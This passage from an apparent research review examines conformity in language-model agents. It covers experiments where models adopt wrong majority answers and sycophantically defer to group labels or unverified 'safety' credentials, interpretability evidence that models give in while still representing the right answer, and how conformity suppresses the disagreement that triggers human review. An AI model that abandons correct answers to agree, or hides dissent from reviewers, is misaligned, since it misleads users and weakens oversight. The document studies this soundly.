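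Repeating each call reduces the uncertainty from randomness in an agent's answers, but not the uncertainty from having few questions. In an example by Miller, where question difficulty varies evenly, averaging two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the result by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. More repetitions can never reduce it by more than two thirds. After a few repetitions, an experimenter who wants an average rate should therefore use the remaining calls for new questions, but one who wants to measure an agent's belief about a particular question still needs to run that question many times.

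The required number counts only the questions that remain after any selection. If an experiment measures only harmful changes and the agent gets 60% of the questions right at first, the experiment needs about 333 questions to get 200 usable ones. Selecting questions on which real agents disagree can require many more. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another model that Hao and colleagues tested, disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. At that rate, finding 200 such questions would take almost 7,000.

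## What makes a language model follow a wrong majority

A rational agent should adjust the weight it gives a majority according to details in the prompt such as how many peers agree and how sure the agent was of its own answer. Other details, such as the colour of the peers' team, have no bearing on the question. If changing such a detail changes the agent's answers, the agent must be giving its peers the wrong weight in at least one of the two conditions. This test is useful because most experiments report only how often agents switch, without calculating a justified posterior.

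### Confidence and plausible alternatives

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) studied how an agent's confidence affects its response to a single peer. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and six sets of multiple-choice questions, half of them factual. They measured the probability the model gave to each option, then told it which option a peer had chosen. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer chose its second most probable option, 29% when the peer chose its least probable option, and 3% when the peer agreed with it.

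The model changed its answer most often when it had given its own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. Cho and colleagues call the second probability "perceived confidence" in the peer, but the model assigned it before receiving the peer's answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model switched more readily when it had already given the two answers similar probabilities.

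Bayes' rule predicts the same pattern. With two options, an agent that gives its answer a probability of 0.55 should switch if an independent peer who is right 60% of the time disagrees. An agent at 0.90 should keep its answer but lower the probability to 0.86. Switching to the option the agent considered least probable is harder to justify. With four options, and a peer who is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong ones, that switch makes sense only if the agent considered its original answer less than 4.5 times as probable as the peer's.

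Other work also links uncertainty to conformity. Soffer and colleagues report that *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) compared 57 school and university subjects and found that models conformed more in subjects where they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity.

Current frontier models also respond to how plausible the majority's answer is. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled in each blank 100 times. It then chose from four words, two candidates and two fillers, 100 times alone. It also chose 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the candidate it had chosen less often alone.

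With ten participants, the share of answers that matched theirs rose by:

- 49 percentage points if the model had often written that word itself;
- 30 points if it had never written the word, but the word was close in meaning to its favourite;
- 24 points if the word was moderately close in meaning;
- 0 points if the word was far from it in meaning.

For words the models had often written themselves, the rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These sentences have no single correct answer, so the majority was not wrong in the way Asch's was. Other people's choices are also reasonable evidence about which word fits best. The results show that majorities can strongly influence frontier models when several answers are acceptable, but they don't show that these models abandon facts they know.

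Rajasekaran and Vasileiou liken cases where a model picks a word it never wrote itself to normative influence, but they do not claim that models feel social pressure. Even this comparison is doubtful, because a model may fail to produce a word in 100 attempts and still rate it a good answer once it appears among the options.

### How the prompt presents the peers

Cho and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the peer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer 58% of the time when the prompt gave no description, 72% when it described the peer as an expert in the relevant field and 46% when it described the peer as an expert in another field. Expertise is a good reason to give a peer more weight, but the rate was also 71% when the prompt described the peer as either an employer or an employee, and neither role is much evidence of scientific knowledge.

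With several peers, the same information had different effects depending on its format. Some peers agreed with the model and the rest gave its second choice. On factual questions, the model responded to the balance of opinion much more consistently when the prompt gave percentages than when it listed each peer's answer separately and the model had to count. The correlation between the margin of agreement and changing the answer was −0.37 with percentages and −0.14 with the list.

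The model also changed its answer more often when the prompt listed the disagreeing peers first, which is a clear sign of bias because the order contained no evidence. Cho and colleagues show this effect only in colour-coded charts and give no separate rate for each order. In a further test with five agents, the agents changed 63% of their answers to difficult factual questions when disagreement came first, the peers had graduate degrees and the prompt included their reasons. The rate was 36% when agreement came first, the peers had only high school diplomas and the prompt left out their reasons. Because all three conditions changed together, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from order.

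The order effect may also depend on the format, since shuffling the peers' answers made little difference in Hao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o.

### Majority size and task difficulty

*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted Asch's task for 12 open-weight models that can process images, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Each image showed a reference line, coloured square or box of dots, and the model had to choose which of two alternatives matched it. The researchers kept only images that the model reliably judged correctly on its own. They then included up to ten wrong answers from other participants in the prompt and measured the probability of the wrong answer.

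In most models, this probability rose steadily with the number of peers, and in some it came close to 1. A few of the larger models levelled off after three or four peers, as people do. The frontier models in the word-choice experiment levelled off at about five peers, and the average shift changed by less than three points between five and ten peers.

Conformity can reasonably level off as the majority grows if peers' errors are correlated. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, five peers provide as much evidence as 1.95 independent ones, and ten provide only as much as 2.22. A plateau at five peers is therefore compatible with sensible discounting, but it is weak evidence of it because the prompts did not explain how the participants had reached their answers.

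Plain repetition may also explain part of the effect of majority size. In Hu and Qu's experiment, it swayed models even without a named speaker. Bellina and colleagues report no control for repetition. They argue that the effect was not just an artefact of the prompt, because conformity almost disappeared when half of the peers answered correctly. But an even split would also cancel the effect of repetition.

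Making the two colours more similar made the images harder and increased conformity. In the main model, Qwen2.5 32B, the rank correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.97.

Relying more on peers when the task gets harder is justified only if the difficulty affects the agent more than it affects them. An agent that is less sure has reason to rely more on others, but harder images should also make the others less reliable. Suppose an agent and three peers judge independently and are equally accurate, and the peers all disagree with the agent. The agent should give the majority's answer a probability of 0.99 if everyone is right 90% of the time, but only 0.69 if everyone is right 60% of the time. A model might assume that human participants looking at colours are less affected by the difficulty than it is, but the experiment did not test this.

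Bellina and colleagues also conclude that confidence does not consistently protect a model from conforming, which appears to contradict the results for GPT-4o-mini. They measured confidence by the logit of the correct answer, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. That probability depends on the difference between the two options' scores, so a high score for the right answer does not imply high confidence if the wrong answer also scores highly. The model was also almost certain about every image when it answered alone, so there was little variation in confidence to study.

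### Allies who give the right answer

In Asch's experiments, one ally greatly reduced conformity. In the image experiment, Qwen2.5 32B also conformed much less when as few as 20% of its peers answered correctly. Soffer and colleagues found a weaker and less consistent effect in 12 text models (3 to 72 billion parameters). Each model had seven peers, of whom zero to five gave the correct answer. The nine tasks ranged from comparing lines drawn in text to multi-step deduction, and the study counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly alone.

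Without group labels, the average conformity rate was 13.3% when all seven peers were wrong and 14.1% when one was right, a difference that was not significant. The average hides a difference between small and large models, shown here for the eight tasks with every number of allies:

| Model size | No ally | 1 ally | 2 allies | 3 allies | 4 allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
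| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion or more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The larger models responded in the right direction. This partly reconciles the two experiments, because the image result also comes from a large model, with 32 billion parameters. However, that model responded much more strongly.

A rational agent would not necessarily react to an ally as strongly as Asch's subjects did. Replacing one of seven equally reliable wrong peers with a correct one leaves six against one, so the net evidence for the wrong answer falls only from seven reports to five. Soffer and colleagues describe the smaller models as following a majority-count rule, because they gave up the wrong answer only as it became outnumbered. An agent with weak evidence of its own could reasonably do the same. The increase with one ally is much harder to explain, because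 the model saw fewer wrong answers and one more right one.

### Group labels and other social details

Bellina and colleagues used 100 differently worded pairs of statements to tell models either that other participants would see their answer or that it would stay private. Most models conformed more when told the answer would be public. The audience doesn't affect which colours match, so these models must have given their peers' answers the wrong weight in at least one of the two conditions. Conformity also fell by up to about 30% when the prompt described the peers as far away or their answers as older, although the images were the same.

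Soffer and colleagues studied group membership in more detail. They divided participants into Group Blue and Group Green, into AI systems and humans, or into model families. Averaged over these three divisions, conformity to a wrong majority was:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
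| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The unlabelled rate of 13.3% shows only how the models responded without labels. That response may have been too strong or too weak, so the rate is not a benchmark for rational behaviour.

The gap between the two colour groups, 16.4% for the model's own and 4.2% for the other, is the clearest evidence of unwarranted weighting. An unexplained colour changes neither the model's own evidence nor the reliability or independence of its peers, so the justified posterior is the same in both conditions. Whatever its value, the model's response was wrong in at least one of them. Swapping the colours gave nearly the same results, so the models were not simply responding to the word "blue".

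This argument does not show whether the models trusted their own group too much or the other group too little. The rate for the other group dropped below the unlabelled rate, and this change was larger than the change for the models' own group. The drop prevented errors here because every majority was wrong, but ignoring the other group would hurt accuracy when that group was right.

Some labels refer to real differences between models, such as which family they belong to. Models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, so an agent has reason to give their agreement less weight. The models tested gave it more weight, following a majority labelled as their own family in 16.4% of trials and a majority labelled as GPT models in 6.9%.

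When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, adding an ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. This increase is also hard to defend, because it would be rational only if the model had reason to think that members of the other group were wrong more often than chance.

Safety credentials had an even larger effect. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the prompt called the wrong peers "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and did not describe the model itself. It fell to 6.2% when the peers lacked the credential. The model could not verify the credential, which is weak evidence of whether a peer can answer a science question, though a model might take it as a sign of general quality.

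### Reasoning, model size and unaided accuracy

When Soffer and colleagues asked the same models to reason step by step instead of replying with only a letter, conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Group labels also had less effect. Conformity was 8.1% when the majority was labelled as the model's own group and 5.6% when it was labelled as the other group, and neither rate differed significantly from 6.7%. Small differences remained only for the colour groups.

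An agent that works through a problem has better evidence of its own, so it should need its peers less. But every majority in this experiment was wrong, so a model that ignored everyone would have scored perfectly. Soffer and colleagues cite other work in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct majority.

Large models were less likely to conform, though the reason is unclear. Without step-by-step reasoning, conformity exceeded 20% in only two of 36 combinations of model and task among models with at least 27 billion parameters. Across all 12 models, however, average conformity did not correlate significantly with size (−0.47) or unaided accuracy (−0.45). With step-by-step reasoning, both correlations were stronger and significant, at −0.78 for size and −0.66 for accuracy.

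Each model usually conformed most on the tasks that other models found hardest, which was the most consistent pattern. Soffer and colleagues conclude that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the problems. This is plausible, but size and accuracy had a correlation of 0.95, so 12 models are too few to separate their effects. Weaker models may also conform more because more of their right answers are lucky guesses.

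Bellina and colleagues are less clear about the effect of model size. They state in their abstract that larger models conform less on simple tasks, but in their discussion they describe conformity as comparable across sizes. Both teams tested models far smaller than today's frontier systems. The only frontier results among these experiments come from the word-choice task, so we don't know whether allies, group labels or public answers affect the newest models the same way.

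### Silent dissent inside the model

An agent's answer does not show whether its view of the question has changed. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for evidence of such a change inside four open-weight models with about 4 to 27 billion parameters. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as which city is the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família. To answer "Madrid", a model first has to identify Spain, which they call the bridge.

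The experiment used only facts for which the model could complete both steps separately and together. After the model had answered correctly alone, three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome", without mentioning a country. A moderator then asked the model to answer again.

Ni and Zou examined the model's residual stream, the set of numbers that each layer reads and updates, just before the model began its second answer. They used two tools to translate these numbers into words. The logit lens shows which words the model would produce if an intermediate layer were its last. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also accounts for how changes in that layer typically affect the final layer, which helps detect words the model is preparing to use but may never output.

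For each model, they measured how often the bridge was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens in layers they had chosen in advance. They then subtracted the rate for a similar but unrelated place, so a score of zero means that the bridge appeared no more often than this control. The table gives the J-lens scores for agents that adopted the peers' wrong answer. In the last two columns, the researchers had replaced the agent's earlier answer with "(answer submitted)":

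| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When the earlier answer was visible, three of the four models still clearly represented the original bridge while giving the majority's answer. The logit lens detected little of the original bridge in the same layers, scoring at most 0.06. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and choice of layers before running the main tests, so they could not pick the most favourable layers afterwards.

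Hiding the earlier answer tests whether a model recovered the bridge from its own previous words. The bridge was still detectable in all four models with the answer hidden, so they could work it out again from the question.

This control also changed how often agents gave in. With the same question and the same peer answers, Qwen3.5-4B gave in more than ten times as often when it could not see its earlier answer. Conformity rates may therefore differ greatly between experiments that show an agent its earlier answer and experiments that use a fresh prompt, as Soffer and colleagues did.

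A detectable bridge shows that the model has processed information that supports its original answer, but not that it still believes that answer. Reading about the Sagrada Família could activate "Spain" even if the model now considers "Rome" more likely. On average, agents that gave in also represented the place associated with the peers' answer more than they represented the control. The score is not a probability for either answer, so we can't use it to calculate excess conformity.

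A low score is equally hard to interpret. In another control, a coordinator told agents to state a particular wrong answer regardless of what they believed. The bridge score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models, probably because an agent that only repeats an answer doesn't need to work out its own.

The researchers strengthened the bridge's representation in agents that had given in to the majority, to test whether it could still affect their answers. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated place instead. Strengthening the bridge had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. The two Qwen models could still use the bridge to reach their original answer, although the result for Qwen3.6-27B is less certain.

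### Training for agreeableness

Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers. Soffer and colleagues cite evidence that such ratings favour sycophantic answers, which agree with the user. Training that rewards agreement with users might also make a model agree with other agents, but the evidence for this is indirect.

Soffer and colleagues argue that training models to please users is not the main explanation. Human raters reward a model for pleasing the user, but a peer is a third party. A general wish to agree would not explain why models follow a group labelled "Group Green" less than an unlabelled one. If training taught models to defer to people, they should also follow human majorities most, but they followed a majority of AI systems in 17.4% of trials and a human majority in 11.8%. The image experiment provides contrary evidence, because models there conformed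 less to "chatbots" than to unspecified participants. But its prompts did not divide participants into AI systems and humans, and Soffer and colleagues explicitly told the model that it was an AI.

One suggestion is that models learned from human writing to favour their own group, which could explain the effect of colour labels. But neither this suggestion nor the arguments against agreeableness as an explanation come from a test of how training changes conformity.

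Experiments with prompts show that models can conform without being told to, but they do not show which stage of training produced the tendency either. GPT-4o-mini changed its answers to factual questions at the same rate, 55%, with or without an instruction to "be agreeable". *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents running on eight models private opinions that differed from the apparent view of their group. Removing an instruction to fit in reduced conformity by an average of 14 percentage points, but the agents still conformed.

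*Not Just RLHF* (2026) studied what happens inside models when simulated peers disagree with them. According to Ni and Zou, it traced the effect of this disagreement to a group of middle layers. That location does not identify the cause, because both the original training on text and later training on human ratings shape those layers.

A more direct test would compare the same model before and after each stage of training, using identical transcripts and a control without peers. If conformity rose after training on human ratings, that stage probably contributed to it. If the original model already conformed as much, its training text or a general tendency to repeat earlier answers would better explain the conformity.

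## How individual conformity becomes a wrong system decision

An agent can conform without changing what the system decides. If four of five agents answer "true" and the fifth switches to match them, a majority vote returns "true" either way. Whether conformity causes a wrong decision depends on how the system collects and combines the agents' answers.

### Conformist error and its missing baseline

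Huang and colleagues define conformist error for the system as a whole. It occurs when the probability

Pr(d = m and m ≠ θ)

is "elevated due to the size or pressure of the majority". As before, d is the system's decision, m is the majority's report and θ is the truth, so this is the probability that the majority is wrong and the system decides the same way.

The definition does not specify a baseline for the elevated probability, and the paper's experiments with fake news and a faulty phone include no run without majority influence. Some wrong majorities arise without any influence. Five agents that answer independently and are each right 60% of the time produce a wrong majority in 31.7% of cases.

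The baseline therefore has to be the same system, with the same agents, questions and aggregator, but without the majority's influence:

Pr(d = m and m ≠ θ | do(show majority)) > Pr(d = m and m ≠ θ | do(hide majority))

A language model used as the aggregator has to receive the agents' reports in some form, so hiding the majority from it means withholding how many agents support each answer.

This comparison also separates two causes of false agreement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes a structural pathway, in which agents make the same mistakes because they share a model, training or prompts, from a dynamic pathway, in which they move toward an apparent consensus. Shared mistakes occur with or without the majority's influence, so they raise both probabilities. Only the dynamic pathway contributes to the difference between them.

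We can split the probability into two factors:

Pr(d = m and m ≠ θ) = Pr(m ≠ θ) × Pr(d = m | m ≠ θ)

The two factors are how often the majority is wrong and how often the decision follows it when it is wrong. Which one conformity can raise depends on when we measure the majority, m. If m is the majority among separate first answers, the agents have not yet influenced each other, so the first factor is the same in both runs and conformity can raise only the second. If m is the majority in the final round and a majority vote decides, the decision always follows m. The second factor is then 1, and conformity can raise only the first, by making the final majority wrong more often. An experimenter should choose one definition of m and use it in both runs.

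A rise in conformist error does not necessarily make the system less accurate. Suppose there are two possible answers and the first-round majority is wrong on 20% of questions. An aggregator that becomes more inclined to follow majorities will follow right ones more often too:

| | Without majority influence | With majority influence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision follows a wrong majority | 60% | 80% |
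| Decision follows a right majority | 90% | 98% |
| All decisions that match a wrong majority | 12% | 16% |
| All decisions that are right | 80% | 82.4% |

Conformist error rises by four percentage points in this example, but the system still answers more questions correctly. Experimenters should report overall accuracy along with conformist error.

### When only the dissent disappears

In one common design, agents answer separately, all revise their answers at the same time, and then take a majority vote. Conformity does not affect the verdict in this design if agents change their answers only to adopt the leading first-round answer. That answer then keeps all its votes and no other answer gains any, so the final vote gives the same result as a vote on the first answers, even with more than two options.

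Even if every dissenter gave in and a test of individual agents showed extreme conformity, the system would make no additional errors, because any verdict that was wrong after the discussion would also have been wrong before it.

When dissenters give in to the majority, the system loses the information in the majority's size. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a 3–2 verdict is right 60% of the time, a 4–1 verdict 77% and a 5–0 verdict 88%. If all dissenters give in, every verdict is 5–0 but only 68.3% are right, so anyone who treats a unanimous verdict as five independent opinions will trust it too much.

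### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for taking a vote among several agents goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right in 68.3% of cases with five members, about 85% with 25 and about 98% with 101.

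Votes can fail the independence condition even when they do not affect one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, but voters who have read the same misleading witness report will still tend to make the same mistake.

A version of the theorem allows for such common causes by requiring votes to be independent only among cases where those causes are the same. It also requires voters to be right more than half the time in each kind of case, which they probably will not be when the shared evidence is misleading. If five agents are each right only 40% of the time on such questions, their majority is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

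If agents' votes influence one another directly, the votes remain dependent even when their common causes are held fixed. Conformity therefore violates the theorem's independence condition in a different way from shared training data, and it can do so even when the agents' evidence is fully independent.

### Speaking in turn

Suppose the same five agents, each with its own evidence that is right 60% of the time, answer one after another. The first two report what their own evidence indicates. Each later agent copies whichever answer is ahead, and follows its own evidence only if there is a tie.

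If the first two agents agree, the other three copy them and the verdict is unanimous. If they disagree, the third agent breaks the tie and the last two copy the result. In both cases, the verdict matches the majority of the first three agents' own views, and the last two agents' evidence has no effect. The system is right 64.8% of the time, the same as three independent voters, although it runs five agents.

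Conformity makes unanimous wrong verdicts much more common. Five independent agents are all wrong in 0.4⁵ of cases, or about 1%. In the sequence, the verdict is unanimous and wrong whenever the first two agents are both wrong, which happens in 0.4² of cases, or 16%.

Some of this copying is rational: as in the information cascades described earlier, the third agent should follow two that agree, whatever its own evidence indicates. But when the lead is worth only one independent report, an agent whose own evidence disagrees has no reason to prefer either answer. Copying costs that agent nothing, but the group loses the information that its evidence disagreed. The table separates the two kinds of copying:

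| How the five agents answer | Verdict is right | Verdict is unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 68.3% | 1% |
| In turn, copying only when the evidence requires it | 67.1% | 16% |
| In turn, with agents 3 to 5 copying any lead | 64.8% | 16% |
| In turn, with everyone copying agent 1 | 60.0% | 40% |

When later agents copy any lead, the vote loses 3.5 points, of which 1.2 come from copying when the evidence favors it and 2.3 from copying when the evidence is balanced. Copying cannot improve the vote here. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision making with competition* (Mann, 2023) reports that independent majority voting is the best way to combine anonymous votes between two options when both are initially equally likely and the evidence for each is equally reliable.

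Copying still raises average individual accuracy from 60% to 62.9%, because the last three agents are right 64.8% of the time. Speaking in turn would therefore look helpful in an evaluation that scores agents one by one.

People show the same combination. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2020) compared groups whose members answered in sequence with groups whose members answered independently. In the first four sessions listed, with 25 questions each, the majority was right on 78 of 100 questions when members answered in sequence and on 91 when they answered independently. Independent groups did better in every session except one, which ended in a tie. The European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* reports that individual votes became more accurate on average, even as majorities were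 wrong more often. In a second experiment, 100 people answered each question. The group eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on a difficult question, a wrong majority among the first few people persisted through all 100.

The harm depends partly on people answering in sequence without first voting independently. Frey and van de Rijt point to earlier experiments in which groups became more accurate when people voted independently and then revised their votes after seeing other people's. *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting*, an agent-based simulation, also suggests that influence can help groups that choose between fixed options.

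### Lost corrections

When only dissenters change their answers, the verdict stays the same. In a useful discussion, some members of a wrong majority would recognise the right answer and adopt it, but conformity can prevent or cancel these corrections.

Conformity can produce a wrong system decision within one round. Suppose five agents decide by majority vote, and three of them start out wrong. If one of the three alone switches to the right answer after reading its peers' messages, the right answer wins 3–2. But if one of the two agents that started out right gives in to the majority at the same time, the wrong answer still wins 3–2. Individual accuracy stays at two out of five, but conformity has kept the system from correcting its error.

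When agents answer over several rounds, one that gives up a correct answer to conform also stops presenting that answer to the others. Hao and colleagues tested how much correct peers matter by constructing the answers of an agent's four peers so that none, one, two or three were correct, with 250 cases for each number. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

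We can use these figures for a rough estimate. Suppose three of five agents are wrong, the two correct agents keep their answers, and each wrong agent independently corrects itself with a probability of 61.2%. Only one correction is needed for a correct majority, so the right answer wins 94% of the time. If one of the two correct agents gives in before the next round, each of the four wrong agents has only one correct peer, and its probability of correcting itself is 14.0%. Two of the four must now correct themselves, so the right answer wins about 10% of the time. If both correct agents give in, the right answer almost never wins.

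These percentages could be far off for a real system, because copies of one model do not correct themselves independently and the constructed cases may not be typical. They do illustrate how one agent's conformity can affect the decision much more than its single vote does. This effect may also help explain why the ordinary discussions that Hao and colleagues ran corrected about as many majority votes as they made wrong.

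### Aggregators that weigh evidence

A simple vote gives all agents equal weight, which wastes information if some are much more reliable than others. According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), Nitzan and Paroush worked out the optimal weighted rule for independent voters of unequal reliability. If both answers are equally likely initially, the weight of an agent that is right with probability p is log(p/(1−p)), the same quantity we used for peers' reports.

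Suppose ten agents assess a false claim. Seven agents who are right 55% of the time say "true", and three experts who are right 90% of the time say "false". Each of the seven adds 0.20 to the log-odds of "true", for a total of 1.40. Each expert subtracts 2.20, for a total of 6.59. The sum is −5.19, so the aggregator correctly decides that the claim is false, although most agents said "true".

Now the experts see the others' answers before the aggregator collects the final reports. An expert that switches to "true" removes 2.20 from one side and adds it to the other, because the aggregator still gives its report the weight of an independent expert opinion:

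| Experts who switch | Log-odds of "true" | Aggregator's probability of "true" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.19 | 0.006 | "False" |
| One | −0.79 | 0.31 | "False" |
| Two | 3.60 | 0.97 | "True" |
| Three | 8.00 | 0.9997 | "True" |

The aggregator still decides correctly after one switch, but after two it gives a false claim a probability of 97%, although the original evidence supports less than 1%. Its formula is correct for independent reports, but it counts an answer that an expert adopted from weak agents as if the expert had reached it independently.

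If each expert switches independently with probability c, the system errs when at least two of them do:

3c²(1 − c) + c³ = 3c² − 2c³

If each expert switches to the wrong answer independently with probability c, the system's probability of error is 2.8% at c = 0.1, 21.6% at c = 0.3 and 50% at c = 0.5. If the experts are copies of one model and always switch together, the probability of error equals c, so at c = 0.3 it is 30% instead of 21.6%.

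Switching to "true" is excess conformity in this case, because an expert that weighs only its own evidence against the seven other reports should give "true" a probability of 0.31, and a lower one once it takes the other two experts into account.

Influence changes only one of the two factors in this example. The first-round majority is wrong either way, but the probability that the decision follows it rises from zero to 21.6% when c is 0.3. An unweighted majority vote would have wrongly chosen "true" from the start, so the experts' conformity would have added no errors. A better aggregator prevents that initial mistake, but it relies on reports that conformity can distort.

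### Review rules that wait for disagreement

Some systems accept an answer if all the agents agree and otherwise send it to a person or a stronger model for review. Conformity can remove the disagreement that triggers this review, so it can harm the system even when it would not change the result of a vote.

Suppose five agents that are each right 60% of the time check a claim, and any split vote goes to a reviewer who is always right. If the agents answer independently, 91% of cases go to review, and the system errs only when all five agents are wrong, in about 1% of cases. If they answer in turn, and the last three copy the first two whenever those two agree, only 48% of cases go to review and the system errs in 16%. If all five answer separately and the dissenters then join the majority, no case goes to review, so every wrong majority becomes a wrong decision and the error rate rises to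 31.7%. Under a plain majority vote, this last kind of conformity would not change any verdict, because the majority stays the same.

When agents disagree, a majority vote often discards the right answer. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three language models from different companies answered 1,754 questions independently and then debated for two rounds. The debate ended in a 2–1 split on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these (25.5%). The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. A reviewer who always recognized when the dissenter was right could have raised this to 84.3%.

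The review method that He and colleagues built examines only split votes and accepts every unanimous answer. If a correct dissenter gives in during the debate, the method never examines that question. They limited the debate to two rounds partly because a longer one might remove the disagreements the method needs. A measured rate such as 25.5% also covers only the dissent that survived the debate, so it does not measure how many correct minorities gave in earlier.

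Huang and colleagues suggest the opposite, triggering an outside check when opinions are unusually uniform. This could catch conformity, but it would also send to review many cases in which agents independently agreed on the correct answer.

### Debate as a martingale

In most of these examples, conformity takes votes away from the right answer. Discussion can also bring votes to it, so the overall effect depends on whether the right answer gains more votes than it loses. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares debates with a plain vote on the agents' first answers and proposes a mathematical model to explain the results.

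The experiments used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on seven sets of questions. A single copy was right 72.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote without debate was right 76.9% of the time. When the agents debated, with each seeing all the others' answers, the majority vote was right 73.8% of the time after two rounds and 70.5% after five. Voting without debate also did best with Llama 3.1 8B. In smaller tests with the larger Qwen2.5-32B and with GPT-4, debate and voting were roughly equal.

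In the model, each agent keeps a positive number for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's number divided by the total. After each round, it adds one to an answer's number for every agent that gave it, including itself. An agent with 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one answers correctly with probability 0.60. If three of five agents answer correctly, its numbers become 6 and 4, and the probability stays at 0.60. If all five are right, the probability rises to 0.80, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 0.30.

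On average, these changes cancel. Let an agent's numbers add up to A, and let its belief in the right answer be p, so that its number for the right answer is Ap. It sees n answers from agents whose average belief is also p, so it expects np of them to be right. Its expected belief after the update is

(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

The agents' accuracy in a debate is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Any one debate may move the agents toward the truth or away from it, but across many debates their average accuracy is the same at the end as at the start.

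The result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees. Choi and colleagues prove that this condition holds if the agents are identical and all see one another. It can fail if each agent sees only its neighbours in a line or a ring, because the agents' beliefs drift apart. The analysis also assumes that all agents answer at the same time, so it does not cover agents that answer in turn.

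The group's vote can become less reliable even when individual accuracy is a martingale, meaning that debate doesn't change it on average. In the example with 3 and 2, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the vote's accuracy falls to 66.7%. All the agents have updated on the same five answers, so they now tend to be right or wrong together. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also notes that debate can change the correlation between agents without making them more accurate on average.

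The theorem also depends on what the agents in the model learn. They use Bayes' rule to estimate how often the group gives each answer, but not how reliable their peers are. A peer that is right 90% of the time therefore influences them no more than one that is right 60% of the time.

An agent that correctly accounted for its peers' reliability would, on average, move toward the truth. Suppose it gives the true answer a probability of 0.50, then receives an independent report that is right 70% of the time. That probability will rise to 0.70 in 70% of cases and fall to 0.30 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.58. The theorem shows that debate has no average benefit for agents that simply add up one another's answers, not that rational agents learn nothing from it.

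### What biased updating changes

The average changes only if agents give right answers more or less weight than wrong ones. If agents in the example count every right answer twice, their expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.68 after one round. If they count every wrong answer twice, perhaps because those answers come with more persuasive reasons, it falls to 0.51.

Agents usually lack access to the correct answer, so they need a signal that correlates with correctness. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that weighting answers by the agents' confidence makes debate drift toward the correct answer if more confident agents are more often right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar drift for agents whose training makes their own critiques of the debate favor the correct answer.

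Following the majority improves agents' accuracy on questions where most of them tend to be right, and lowers it where most tend to be wrong. Suppose that, after seeing the five answers, agents add all five points to the most common answer. If each agent was right 60% of the time before, it will now be right 64% of the time on average, because the majority is right more often than any one agent. If each was right only 40% of the time, its accuracy will fall to 36%.

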